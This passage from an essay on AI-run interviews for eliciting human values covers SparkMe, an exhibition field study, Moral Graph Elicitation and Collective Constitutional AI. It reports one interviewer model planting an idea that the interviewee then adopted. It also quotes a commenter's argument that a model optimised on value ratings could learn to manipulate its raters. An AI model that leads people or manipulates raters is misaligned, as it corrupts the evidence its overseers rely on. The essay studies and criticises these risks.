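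Nobody can calculate the best sequence of questions in advance, because it depends on answers the respondent hasn't given yet. SparkMe approximates it. After every two turns, a planning model simulates three ways the next three turns could go, writing both the questions and the answers, and recommends the path with the highest expected gain in utility. Another model takes notes and marks subtopics as complete. The interviewer model asks the actual questions. In practice, it ends the interview when no subtopics are left on the agenda, and the utility formula influences which subtopics go on the agenda and in what order.

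Planning ahead can also lead the interviewer to introduce ideas that the interviewee hasn't mentioned. In an example with a simulated lawyer, the planner generated a possible answer in which the lawyer said that AI helps to "stress-test" assumptions. The interviewer then asked about using AI as a "stress test" for the lawyer's reasoning, and the lawyer replied that this was how they used it. A researcher who read only the reply would probably credit the lawyer with the idea.

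The developers compared SparkMe with four other interviewers on 200 simulated workers based on people's survey responses. One of the four, Interview-GPT, follows Wuttke and colleagues in relying on a single prompt.

| System | How it chooses questions | Final coverage | Peak utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparkMe | Plans with simulated conversations | 0.977 | 1.017 |
| Interview-GPT | One model, guided by a prompt | 0.930 | 0.807 |
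| MimiTalk | One model supervises another | 0.903 | 0.882 |
| LLM-Roleplay | One model works through the guide in order | 0.894 | 0.636 |
| StorySage | Several models, designed for biographies | 0.643 | 0.656 |

A prompt alone therefore achieved most of SparkMe's coverage and did better than two systems that use several models. SparkMe reached its level of coverage within 38 turns, while the developers let Interview-GPT continue for up to 72. SparkMe's lead in utility is larger, but it was designed to increase utility, and no other system got credit for emergent subtopics. All the systems ran on a fairly small open model, and the developers found the same ranking with GPT-4.1-mini, which is also small. Geiecke and Jaravel's case for a single prompt depends on a capable model, so a test with a stronger one might show less benefit from planning.

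SparkMe's developers also tested it with 70 workers in seven professions, randomly assigning half to SparkMe and half to MimiTalk. On a five-point scale, participants rated SparkMe higher for coverage (4.37 versus 3.14), depth (4.06 versus 3.09) and adapting to their answers (4.09 versus 3.49). They found the two about equally clear and comfortable. Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research then read 20 transcripts without knowing which system had produced them, and also rated SparkMe higher for probing (3.85 versus 2.70). They rated MimiTalk higher for preserving the participant's authorship of the account (4.20 versus 3.75), though with so few transcripts this difference could be due to chance.

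These are the best results from real respondents for any of the controlled systems described here. But MimiTalk also has a second model that supervises the interview and enforces constraints, so the study compares two forms of control. We can't tell from it whether SparkMe would beat a well-written prompt with human respondents, or how SparkMe compares with a human interviewer.

### Four questions at an exhibition

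Rules can also come from studying good interviewers. A team of design researchers analysed 11.7 hours of interviews with ten professional service designers to learn which remarks call for a follow-up and what it should explore. They turned the results into instructions for a language model. After each answer, the model looks for something worth probing, such as an emotion or a change in behaviour, chooses a direction and writes one question. If it finds nothing, it returns to an earlier remark or raises a new topic.

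In a field experiment published in 2026, the team used this method to interview visitors to a crowded public exhibition who had just tried an exercise system. The 359 participants, aged 7 to 90, answered a fixed opening question and three follow-ups by speaking to a tablet. In one group, the model wrote the follow-ups using the designers' framework. In a second, it wrote them with only a short prompt describing its role and the exercise system. The third group got three fixed follow-ups.

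People said about as much with the framework as with the short prompt. The median participant's answers came to 112 characters with the framework, 110.5 with the short prompt and 84 with fixed questions. But the framework changed what the questions were about. With the framework, 56% of the follow-ups asked for details of what had happened. With the short prompt, the most common type (37%) asked about ideas or ideal situations, which invites people to make up an opinion on the spot. Negative feelings and concerns accounted for 22% of the coded remarks with the framework and 13% with the short prompt.

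The framework also helped when people had nothing to say. When one visitor answered "Nothing in particular", the model using the framework asked about an earlier remark on being able to go at one's own pace. After an "I don't know", the model with the short prompt jumped to a generic question about improvements.

This is good evidence that specific instructions improve an interview, but it doesn't show that a prompt is insufficient, because the designers' framework was part of a prompt. Geiecke and Jaravel's prompt already tells the model to ask for concrete events and to try another angle when someone is stuck. A fairer test would compare the framework with a prompt like theirs.

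The interview also always ended after three follow-ups. That suits a visitor who is about to walk away, but it leaves little room to reach a value, and the framework mostly leads away from values. When a visitor said the exercise was fun, the follow-ups moved towards specific behaviour, whereas a laddering interviewer would have asked why fun mattered.

### What the rules cost

Explicit rules make an interview easier to check. LadderTeam's report on each session lists missed chances to go deeper. A researcher who disagrees with the gate can change its conditions and rerun the interview with the same script. When a prompted model moves on, the transcript may not show why.

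But to write the rules, researchers have to decide in advance what a finished chain looks like. LadderTeam's gate requires the consequence to come before the value, so a respondent who began with responsibility to the family and only later mentioned the wasted drink would need further questions to pass it. Counting levels, as the gate does, can't establish whether a criterion is more than instrumental, which is the test Klingefjord and colleagues use. That judgment still falls to the model that assigns the labels, the respondent who types "stop" or a researcher who reads the transcript afterwards.

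Some loss of flexibility is deliberate. Gårdhus and colleagues fix the main questions because they want interviews they can compare, and a software team asking about a screen layout has good reason to keep people on the subject. But in an interview about values, a change of subject may be the most informative part. Some of the people Anthropic interviewed started with office work and ended up talking about their families. A drift guard that treated office work as the confirmed concern might have steered them back to it.

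## How Moral Graph Elicitation interviews people about their values

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model chooses the order of the questions, much as in Geiecke and Jaravel's interviews, but it has to keep asking until it can write down a value in one particular format. Klingefjord and colleagues, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, chose this format because they think people who try to state their values usually state something else, such as a slogan, a rule or a preference. They believe that values lie behind these statements, that an interview can bring those values out, and that developers should train AI models on them.

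### What is wrong with slogans and preferences

The Meaning Alignment Institute's main example is a message to ChatGPT from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asking what to do. When people are asked how ChatGPT should reply, some want it to send her to a religious leader, while others say that the choice is hers alone. *OpenAI x DFT*, the institute's 2023 report on the method's first trial, which OpenAI funded, calls such answers "ideological commitments" and looks for the reasons behind them. Someone who wants the girl to talk to a religious leader may think she needs wise people in her life to advise her well. Someone who says "her body, her choice" may recognise that people have to live with their decisions. People on either side could accept both reasons, and a chatbot could act on both in a single reply.

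The Institute has a similar complaint about the World Values Survey, which asks 60,000 people whether they agree with statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith." The survey never asks what faith or science protects in their lives. The Institute suspects that the answers to that question would overlap far more than the ratings do, but nobody has conducted those interviews.

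Preferences have a different weakness. They record a choice without the reason for it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later and broader statement of the theory, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that putting career before relationships looks the same in the data whether a person did it out of ambition or under pressure from others. Written statements can include reasons, but they can also include anything else. In Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, the statements that won support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice." Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that two people who vote for such a statement necessarily share a value.

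Edelman and colleagues argue that asking people follow-up questions about what they mean only postpones this problem, because a model with no account of what a value is can't identify an adequate answer. This is a fair criticism of an interviewer that only has instructions to probe. It also means that the quality of the interview is limited by the account of values it relies on.

### From criteria to attentional policies

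Klingefjord and colleagues start from Taylor's definition of values as criteria of choice that are not merely instrumental. Taylor sees values as a language for comparing options, in which one option looks noble and another mundane. In the restaurant example, the wish for an intimate conversation fits the definition because it would still matter if the two friends met in a park. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic is a bit vague and don't try to defend it in full.

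Taylor's definition identifies the right kind of criterion but gives an interviewer little guidance on how to find one. For that, Klingefjord and colleagues draw on research into how people search through options. This research treats a choice as a series of smaller decisions to keep or drop an option, so what a person pays attention to along the way is related to the criteria they are using. The interviewer can therefore ask people what they pay attention to. Each answer is an attentional policy, a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice.

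*Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021), an early draft of the theory, explains why Edelman calls a value a policy. He describes making a witty remark to colleagues. He chose that remark over silence or a second-best joke, but he had made a bigger choice earlier, when he decided to keep looking for witty things to say. That decision determined which remarks occurred to him. Policies also compete, since nobody can look for a clever phrase while also checking how people react to each word and staying aware of their own feelings. Edelman thinks policies are more revealing than a wish list because a person has to give up some kinds of attention to have others.

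People adopt many policies for purely practical reasons. In Edelman's examples, a driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and an employee speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone who is imprecise. A third person has started being more honest with friends. After they opened up about a struggle, the friendship felt closer and the friend was unexpectedly helpful. They take these benefits as signs that honesty is part of the kind of friendship they want. Klingefjord and colleagues call this third kind of policy a constitutive attentional policy, because the person considers attending to such things part of living well.

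In the final definition, a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that a person often uses together in the same kind of choice. A values card lists these policies under a title and a short summary.

Edelman suggests several questions for telling constitutive policies from instrumental ones. The interviewer first asks why the policy is wise. If the person gives a few reasons that all concern one outcome, such as staying alive, that suggests the policy is instrumental. Scattered reasons, and a sense that there are more to discover, suggest that it is constitutive. The interviewer then asks the person to imagine getting the same benefits without the policy, or having a clone who could pay attention for them. The driver would gladly let a clone watch the road, but few people would send one to confide in a friend. Finally, the interviewer asks whether the person is also watching for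 results. Edelman says he has found that these signs almost always coincide, but he gives no figures.

### Three ways of being honest

Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the format with three cards that most people would file under "honesty".

| Card | Some of the things the person pays attention to |
|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | doubts about a claim because of the methods behind it; the difference between fact and speculation |
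| Honest Exchange | precise wording; details that do justice to the subject; openings for the other person to share what they know |
| Embodied Authenticity | bodily sensations of openness or constriction; chances to speak from the heart even when it is risky |

If a friend asked each of these people whether her novel was any good, the first might say that they rarely read fiction and aren't sure their opinion is worth much. The second might go through the chapters that worked and ask what she was aiming for in the others, and the third might tell her that it didn't move them. All three would say in a survey that they value honesty, but a model that imitated one of them would annoy people who wanted it to act like another. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore use the list of policies to decide whether two people share a value, and treat the title and summary as unimportant because a model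 generates them.

The lists are less distinct than their titles. Both Epistemic Humility and Honest Exchange include acknowledging the limits of one's own knowledge. Epistemic Humility also lists the sense of purpose that comes from refining one's beliefs, which sounds more like a reward for living by the value than a criterion for choosing what to say. Embodied Authenticity is problematic as training material because a language model has no body in which words could resonate. People in the interviews say what they would attend to themselves, but a model will apply their answers. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a model may sometimes differ from the best values for a person.

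### From a scenario to a card

The interview starts with a scenario in the form of a message that ChatGPT might receive. Participants in the trial could choose a message from the girl considering an abortion, a parent whose 10-year-old son spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do homework, or a user who wants to know what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its response. This wording already discourages people from voting for a particular answer, although many still do.

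For example, a participant might pick the homework scenario and write that children must do as their parents tell them. The model's instructions allow it to use one or more of four strategies to get from that statement to attentional policies.

The model usually begins with similar choices, asking what the participant pays attention to when they themselves act on the value they seem to be expressing. If the participant responds with another rule or a slogan, the model can ask what good thing the rule is meant to make possible, or what they look at when deciding that the rule is right. If the participant says that discipline is important in life and can't get any further, the model can turn to personal history and ask about a time when they lived by this value or a similar one, and what they noticed then. If no story comes to mind, it can ask about a role model they admire for embodying the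 value, and what that person would pay attention to.

Once the model has a set of policies, it is instructed to check that they are constitutive for the participant and not merely instrumental. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* also claims that the chatbot checks that it isn't planting a value in someone's mind or settling for one that just sounds good. The model that conducts the interview is also responsible for these checks.

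A separate prompt turns the policies into a card, and the participant can ask for changes until they are satisfied. Inspiring Discipline, a card from the parenting scenario, has four policies, which direct ChatGPT's attention to examples of discipline that could inspire the user, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. The sense of achievement is plausibly something a person cherishes. But "strategies for instilling discipline" looks like a means to an end, and a parent would probably be happy to let a clone handle it. If so, the check missed the kind of criterion it was supposed to remove.

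### When two people get the same card

Researchers merge cards that express the same value, a step Klingefjord and colleagues call deduplication. If every participant kept a card in their own words, researchers could not tell how many people share a value or compare one person's value with another's.

Midway through the interview, the model drafts a new card, and the program compares it with a pool of standard cards before showing the participant a card. The pool is empty at the start of the study. The program converts the new card's list of policies into an embedding, a string of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and uses this to find the nearest cards in the pool. A model then judges whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees that card instead of the new one and says how well it represents what they care about. Otherwise,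 the program adds the new card to the pool.

Under the written criteria, two cards match only if someone following one card's list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other's. Each author would also have to feel that the other's card fully captures what they care about, and both cards would need roughly the same level of detail. If the lists still differ, both authors would have to see the difference as an oversight and agree to correct both cards.

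This test is stricter than the one in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's plan that preceded the trial. That plan treated two values as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. Two people who both refuse to flatter a friend would then share a value, even if one watches for false impressions and the other for a tightness in the chest. The stricter test fits the theory better because it compares what people attend to.

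However, the test depends on what the two participants would say, and a model has to guess the answer for both of them. The participant who is present can object to the card, but the person whose interview produced it has already left. The first person to express a value also influences the wording for everyone who follows. For example, a participant might think that a boy should learn discipline from his relatives and not from celebrities. If the program offers them Inspiring Discipline, they will see "role models" on the list and may well approve it. The card then omits their objection to celebrities unless they notice that it is missing.

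### Up the ladder or back into the choice

Laddering also treats the first answer as a starting point, and some of its questions are similar to these. Asking for a personal story resembles Reynolds and Gutman's advice to have people recall the last real occasion. Asking about a role model resembles their question about why friends do the same thing, since both let people talk about someone else when they can't explain themselves. The question about the underlying good is practically a laddering question.

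But the two interviews lead in different directions. A laddering interviewer seeks a more general answer with each question, which in the wine-cooler interview led to "responsibility to family". Klingefjord and colleagues think abstract words like "family" and "justice" have too little substance to shape a model's behaviour. Their interviewer would probably treat "responsibility to family" as a starting point and ask what the respondent pays attention to when spending the family's money. The respondent might look for things that everyone will enjoy, or for a chance to save for a child's plans. They might also just check that there is enough left for rent, but that would be an instrumental policy and shouldn't appear on the card.

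A values card contains more detail than the value at the top of a ladder, but it leaves out the steps that lead there. The means–end chain connects the size of a bottle to a family budget through the warm drink and the wasted money. A card would omit those two steps because they matter only for their consequences. Without them, the card is nearly useless to someone deciding which bottle to sell. The omission could also be a drawback in training a model, since good advice often depends on mundane considerations like cost, which the model would have to learn about from somewhere else.

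Laddering interviews traditionally stop when the respondent runs out of answers, while Moral Graph Elicitation stops when the model can confidently write the card. Moral Graph Elicitation therefore doesn't automatically treat a tired respondent as having reached a value. But a language model can write a convincing list of policies for almost any value after very little conversation, so its confidence isn't good evidence that the participant supplied the details.

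### Attending and valuing

Klingefjord and colleagues give several reasons for basing values on attention. The most practical is that a list of policies makes it easier to judge a chatbot's reply. A reviewer can check whether a reply gave the user an opening to share what they know, but would struggle to check whether it was honest in general. They also think such values are harder to fake, because people learn what a value draws their attention to only by living by it regularly. A rousing speech can get a crowd to repeat a slogan without giving them that experience. Edelman's draft describes how an interviewer could use this. Someone who claims a policy of being vulnerable should be able to recall recent opportunities for it, including some they passed up, and know when it doesn't apply, such as when giving a stranger directions.

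Their most ambitious claim is that constitutive attentional policies are closer to what people really care about than goals or preferences are, and that a model trained on them is therefore less prone to over-optimization, in which a model pursues a stand-in for what people want so hard that it fails to serve what they actually want. A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a LessWrong post announcing the work, disagreed, arguing that a model pushed hard enough to produce text that people rate highly on a given value would still have an incentive to manipulate the raters. The commenter thought the method works because a language model with ordinary human common sense applies the cards gently, and that the format only determines how much people spell out and how much they leave to the model. This objection seems right about over-optimization, but it doesn't affect the more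 modest claim that a detailed list is easier to check than a single word.

A more basic objection is that people can pay attention to something without valuing it. An anxious parent may listen for coughs all night and wish they could stop. The constitutive test is meant to exclude such cases, since the parent would happily let a clone do the listening. It is less clear how the method would deal with values that people hold without paying attention to them. A thoroughly honest person may never consider lying, so they may not mention honesty when an interviewer asks what they paid attention to in a recent conversation.

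What people attend to also depends on how a choice is presented. *Selective Integration*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes a theory in which people gather information through a narrow window of attention that favours whatever fits their current goal. The theory is meant to explain why people may choose differently when they have to reject one of two options instead of accepting one, or when a decoy option is added. Edelman could answer that a policy is a commitment that outlasts any one choice. But the interview relies on the few choices a participant happens to recall, and on their memory of what they attended to. Edelman concedes that this information takes more introspection and articulacy to provide than a preference does, and is much harder to verify. Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute worried that this could favour introspective people,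 and that the interview might work better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians.

The definition also rules out some things that many people would call their deepest values. Edelman sets aside political causes, standards that people want others to meet, and visions of what is right for everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that values may lead a person to adopt a cause, and they want the interviewer to find those values. But someone who opposes abortion because they believe it kills a child is mainly making a claim about what everybody owes the unborn, and that claim is missing from a list of things to attend to when comforting a frightened girl. The question about the underlying good also works only if a rule exists for the sake of something else. A believer who follows a rule because God commanded it may not think it needs any further purpose.

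The Institute's plan for the trial applied the same approach to what it called "bad values". If a participant begins with "white supremacy", the interviewer looks for a relatable motive, such as "protecting my community", that the participant can endorse on reflection. Other people could endorse it too, but the participant may have a much smaller community in mind than they do.

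## How elicited values are combined into training input

When several values cards apply to the same question, a model needs a way to choose among them. For example, a card about discipline and a card about curiosity could each guide ChatGPT's advice to a parent whose son won't do his homework. Klingefjord and colleagues reject choosing the most popular value, averaging the values, or choosing the ones that the widest range of people share. They argue that people live in different circumstances, and that an average discards what each person has learned about their own. They also argue that people's values improve with experience, so a method that picks the values typical of the population ignores the people who have learned the most.

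Participants say how the values are related, and their answers form a moral graph, a network of values cards joined by arrows called edges. Each edge points from one card to another that participants judged wiser in a particular context.

### Did this person become wiser?

A context is a short phrase that picks out what is morally important in a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress". A language model writes these phrases, and participants see them when they vote.

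Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there. This may be because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one against something else that matters. For example, a person who values both honesty and tact might arrive at a value that shows when each should come first. The definition draws on Taylor and the philosopher Ruth Chang. It only compares two values at a time, so people don't have to agree on an ultimate standard of right and wrong.

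Few participants would find it easy to apply this definition to two lists of attentional policies, so the program turns each comparison into a story. A model first groups cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other, then works through a pair in steps. For the cards Inspiring Discipline and Igniting Curiosity, it wrote that both were really about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be a more powerful source of growth than discipline alone. It then revised the old policies one by one, changing "strategies for instilling discipline" to guiding people towards their passions. Finally, it wrote a first-person story whose narrator used to stick to routines and felt exhausted, then talked to a friend about astronomy and happily spent hours reading about it.

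Each participant judges three stories. They see each story beside both cards and say whether the person in it became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If a majority says yes, the program adds an edge. The Meaning Alignment Institute also required the answers to vary little. The model writes every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, which might persuade some participants to say yes. Klingefjord and colleagues also accept that participants may not mean the same thing by "wiser" as the researchers do.

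Some pairs of values have no edge between them. For example, participants considered neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other, because neither value explains what was important about the other. Moving between them would be a "shift in focus". About 4% of the time, a conflict remained and no third value could balance the two sides. In those cases the model has to use its discretion, without a recommendation from the graph.

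The votes can also form a cycle, for example when voters judge value B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. The trial produced one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its edges. They expect more cycles in disputes where one side can only win if the other loses, and suggest handling those by voting or by training separate models for different groups.

### PageRank with three cards

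Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning card in each context with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages. In PageRank, a link raises a page's rank more if it comes from a page that itself ranks highly. Likewise, an edge in a moral graph counts for more if it comes from a card that people have already judged wiser than another card.

Suppose that there are three cards in a context. One participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, so B points to A and A points to D. Now imagine a reader who moves from card to card forever. The reader follows an edge 85% of the time and jumps to a random card the other 15%. D has no outgoing edge, so from there the reader always jumps to a random card, which could be D again. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it. Writing B, A and D for the three scores:

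B = 0.05 + 0.85 × D/3

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (D/3 + B)

D = 0.05 + 0.85 × (D/3 + A)

The 0.05 is each of the three cards' equal share of the 15% chance of a random jump. The three scores must add up to 1, and solving the equations gives the following scores.

| Card | Direct votes | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.18 |
| A | 1 | 0.34 |
| D | 1 | 0.47 |

If we only counted votes, A and D would tie. PageRank ranks D higher because its one vote comes from a card that has a vote of its own. The 85% figure, known as the damping factor, is the customary choice, but Klingefjord and colleagues don't report which figure they used. They compare the method to filling an unusual job by asking everyone in the world to recommend the best person they know, and following the recommendations from person to person. A direct vote would favour someone many people have heard of.

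But the participant who preferred A to B may never have seen D. They might have liked A for something that D leaves out, and PageRank would still count their vote in D's favour. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people's judgments carry over in this way. They say the assumption seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research. Their evidence is a survey in which people judged the cards next to their own, which tests single edges but not chains of two.

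The scores also depend on which pairs of cards the program turns into stories. Suppose it had also generated a story about someone moving from B straight to D, and voters had approved it. B's influence would then split between A and D, and the scores would be about 0.20 for B, 0.52 for D and 0.28 for A, down from 0.34 even though nobody had changed their mind about A. In the trial, participants produced 85 cards, which could form 3,570 pairs, and the final graph had 100 edges. A model chose which pairs to try, and a card can't get votes unless a story ends with it.

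### Five hundred Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of the three scenarios, about abortion, homework or the weapons at the Capitol riot, and GPT-4 interviewed them about it. The median participant took 15 minutes for the whole process, including the votes. Of the participants, 97% ended up with a values card, including some who had started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". After the program had merged similar cards, 95% said the resulting card represented them well. The researchers report that 89.1% felt well represented by the process as a whole.

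The Meaning Alignment Institute was most encouraged by the political results. Republicans and Democrats expressed slightly different values in the interviews, but in many cases both agreed that some third value was wiser than either. The program kept edges when few people disagreed about their direction, without selecting for support from both parties. In the Institute's first report, 71 possible edges had received enough votes to consider, and only two failed because people disagreed about which value was wiser. The later count of 100 edges presumably used a different threshold.

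However, each edge rests on few votes. With 500 people judging three stories each, there were at most 1,500 judgments, or an average of 15 voters per edge even if every judgment concerned an edge in the final graph. Those voters also weren't a representative sample of Americans, because the program showed people the stories closest in meaning to their own values. An edge between two religious values, for example, would mostly have been judged by people who had said something similar in their interviews. They may have been the best people to ask, but their agreement is less surprising because people who might have objected to an edge were less likely to see its story.

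The most quoted result of the trial is that 89% of participants endorsed the outcome, but Klingefjord and colleagues describe this figure in two ways. In their account of the survey, they showed each participant their own value, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. They then asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% said it had. In an appendix, they say that the same survey asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own, and that 89% did.

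Participants could accept their card's position as fair without ranking a stranger's value above their own, just as someone can think that their candidate lost a fair election without thinking that the winner was better. If they did rank a stranger's value higher, that would be strong evidence that the edges track something participants recognise as wisdom. Mere acceptance is useful but much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the process didn't annoy them. The abstract says that participants thought the final graph was fair, although the survey showed each of them only three cards from it. Edelman and colleagues later wrote that 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair.

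### Borrowed cards and expert values

Klingefjord and colleagues also used the trial to test whether the method meets their requirements for an alignment target. To see whether values generalize to new situations, they asked participants which cards would be wise to apply in their own scenario. Some cards came from people who had discussed the same scenario, and others from people who had discussed a different one. Participants chose cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time and those from the same scenario 38.2% of the time.

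This is weaker evidence that the cards generalize than it seems, because the program selected the cards beforehand. It took the 12 most popular and the 12 newest, ranked them by how close they were in meaning to the participant's own value, and showed the top six. A card from another scenario therefore appeared only if it resembled something the participant had just said about this one. The test shows that people like cards similar to their own, wherever those cards come from, but not how a typical card about parenting would fare in a conversation about abortion. Testing that would require picking cards at random, preferably for a scenario that nobody had been interviewed about.

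Even without the selection, the result would raise the question of whether the target is fine-grained, which is another requirement. If a card from the homework scenario suits a question about the Capitol riot equally well, it probably contains little that is specific to parenting. In all three scenarios a user wants advice or information from a chatbot, so a card about helping people think for themselves could fit all of them.

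Scalability requires that values get wiser as more people take part. Klingefjord and colleagues looked at whether the values of people with relevant experience rose to the top without anyone naming the experts in advance. They used a model to search the abortion interviews for participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one, and found 60. These participants had expressed 20 different values. The most common, Informed Autonomy, came up in about 13 of the 60 interviews (22%). As the researchers added edges to the graph, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results, while its rank by direct votes got slightly worse.

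According to the abstract, the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but the evidence is one card in one scenario. Informed Autonomy was the most common value in the group, but most of the group expressed something else, and the researchers don't show what happened to the other 19 values. One participant who called abortion murder also told the interviewer that they had once thought they were pregnant and would have had an abortion. That could well make them an expert by this test, but voters judged a different card, Faith-Anchored Personal Growth, to be wiser than theirs. The trial shows that PageRank can favour a value common among people with experience. We would need many more cases to know whether it tends to, or whether Informed Autonomy rose because most Americans would find it attractive anyway.

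The evidence for robustness, meaning resistance to outside influence, is indirect. A model rated how ideological each participant's first message was, and the researchers found no correlation between this rating and whether participants said in a survey that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. People who arrived with slogans were as satisfied as everyone else, so they probably didn't feel that the chatbot was trying to convert them. But the trial didn't include anyone trying to influence the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues limit their claim to well-meaning people who repeat slogans, and leave hackers and organised campaigns for later work.

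### Voting without asking why

The main alternative is to have people vote on what an AI model should do instead of interviewing them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults and used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, including "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that training on a constitution couldn't satisfy, such as reporting crimes.

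To choose among these, Huang and colleagues grouped participants by their voting patterns, which produced two groups. A statement's score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.57. The cutoff turned out to be about 0.72, so that statement would fail despite its large overall majority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair because a statement needs strong support in both groups. However, the formula doesn't protect people whose opinion is rare in both groups.

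The researchers then combined similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They used a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares pairs of responses according to such principles and these comparisons become training data.

Voters are not asked for their reasons, which can differ even when they agree with the same statement. For example, one initial statement was that the AI should protect free speech. One person might agree because they distrust censors, and another because they want to hear opposing arguments. A model that presented opposing views would satisfy only the second person. Klingefjord and colleagues also complain that the statements with the broadest support are often empty, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities."

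However, Huang and colleagues did train two models, one on the public's constitution and one on the constitution that Anthropic had written for Claude, and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% versus 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% versus 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. It represented Americans' political opinions slightly less well across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's emphasis on impartiality. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

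These results show that a different constitution produces a different model, but not that the model follows its constitution, which Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to measure. *C3AI* (2025) also noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The constitution also has no rule for resolving conflicts between principles, and Huang and colleagues left this to the model. Edges and contexts are meant to provide such a rule.

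The two projects have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Moral Graph Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 Americans | 500 Americans |
| What people contribute | Statements, and votes on statements | An interview, and votes on stories |
| What decides the outcome | Agreement across two groups | Majority votes, then PageRank |
| Who merges similar entries | Researchers | A language model |
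| Conflicts | Left to the model | Handled by context and edges, with some gaps |
| Trained and tested a model | Yes | No |

Klingefjord and colleagues compared participants' reactions to the two methods by running two Polis votes of their own, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. In one, they repeated the earlier project's request for chatbot rules and reused statements from it. In the other, they asked how ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion, and started the vote with the first messages from 25 of their interviews. They asked interviewees and Polis voters similar follow-up questions, such as whether they trusted the process, and Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant one. After the interviews, for example, 75.2% said they had gained respect for other participants and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values.

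The second Polis vote is a good idea because it keeps the subject the same. But its participants voted on raw first messages, the slogans and rules that the interviews are designed to get past. They also had no chatbot asking about their opinions and writing them up on a card. People may be more satisfied after an interview because of the attention they received, whether or not the card is better for training a model. A vote on finished values cards, without stories or edges, would have helped separate the benefit of the interview from the benefit of the graph.

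### From a graph to a model

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to train a model on a moral graph. The simpler one starts by generating several replies to a user's message. A language model identifies the context, such as a problem with motivation, and looks up the highest-ranked card for it. Human raters or another model then score how well each reply follows the card's attentional policies, and training favours replies with high scores. The process repeats at every turn because a different card would apply if, for example, a parent who began by asking for advice started to panic.

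The other way is to write a reply for every card that applies in a context, and train a reward model, a program that scores replies, to prefer those based on higher-ranked cards. This uses the edges directly, but it also makes training rely more heavily on the ranking, so a clumsy reply based on the top card would count as better than an excellent reply based on the next one down. Klingefjord and colleagues say that both approaches need more work to find out whether they are viable.

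The closest thing to a demonstration is a conversation about a child who doesn't want to take his Ritalin. One of the researchers played the parent, and GPT-4 had instructions to look up suitable cards and use them in its replies. The researchers compared this with a conversation in which Claude 2.1 picked the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn. The cards gave more specific guidance than the principles. But this was a single conversation, the two models were different, and GPT-4 was prompted to use the cards rather than trained on the graph.

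In the same 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph, and would soon know whether users preferred it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The Meaning Alignment Institute described the planned graph as "synthetic", which suggests that a model would generate the values. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal, Klingefjord had promised an openly available model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months, with paid crowd workers to evaluate the model. He thought the most likely cause of failure was that the graph would have to be much bigger to improve on existing methods. The proposal raised $5,550. In his final report, he wrote only that other sources had funded the project, and directed readers to the institute's newsletter for updates.

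This work led to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. It is meant to give better answers to harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. To make its training data, the developers collected and generated such questions, then had a language model work out which attentional policies were relevant to each and write a response based on them. WiseLLama also labels the parts of its answers that draw on a particular policy. In one example, it links a remark about extreme sports to "feelings of being fully alive and present in the moment". The labels make the model easier to audit if they reflect what shaped the answer.

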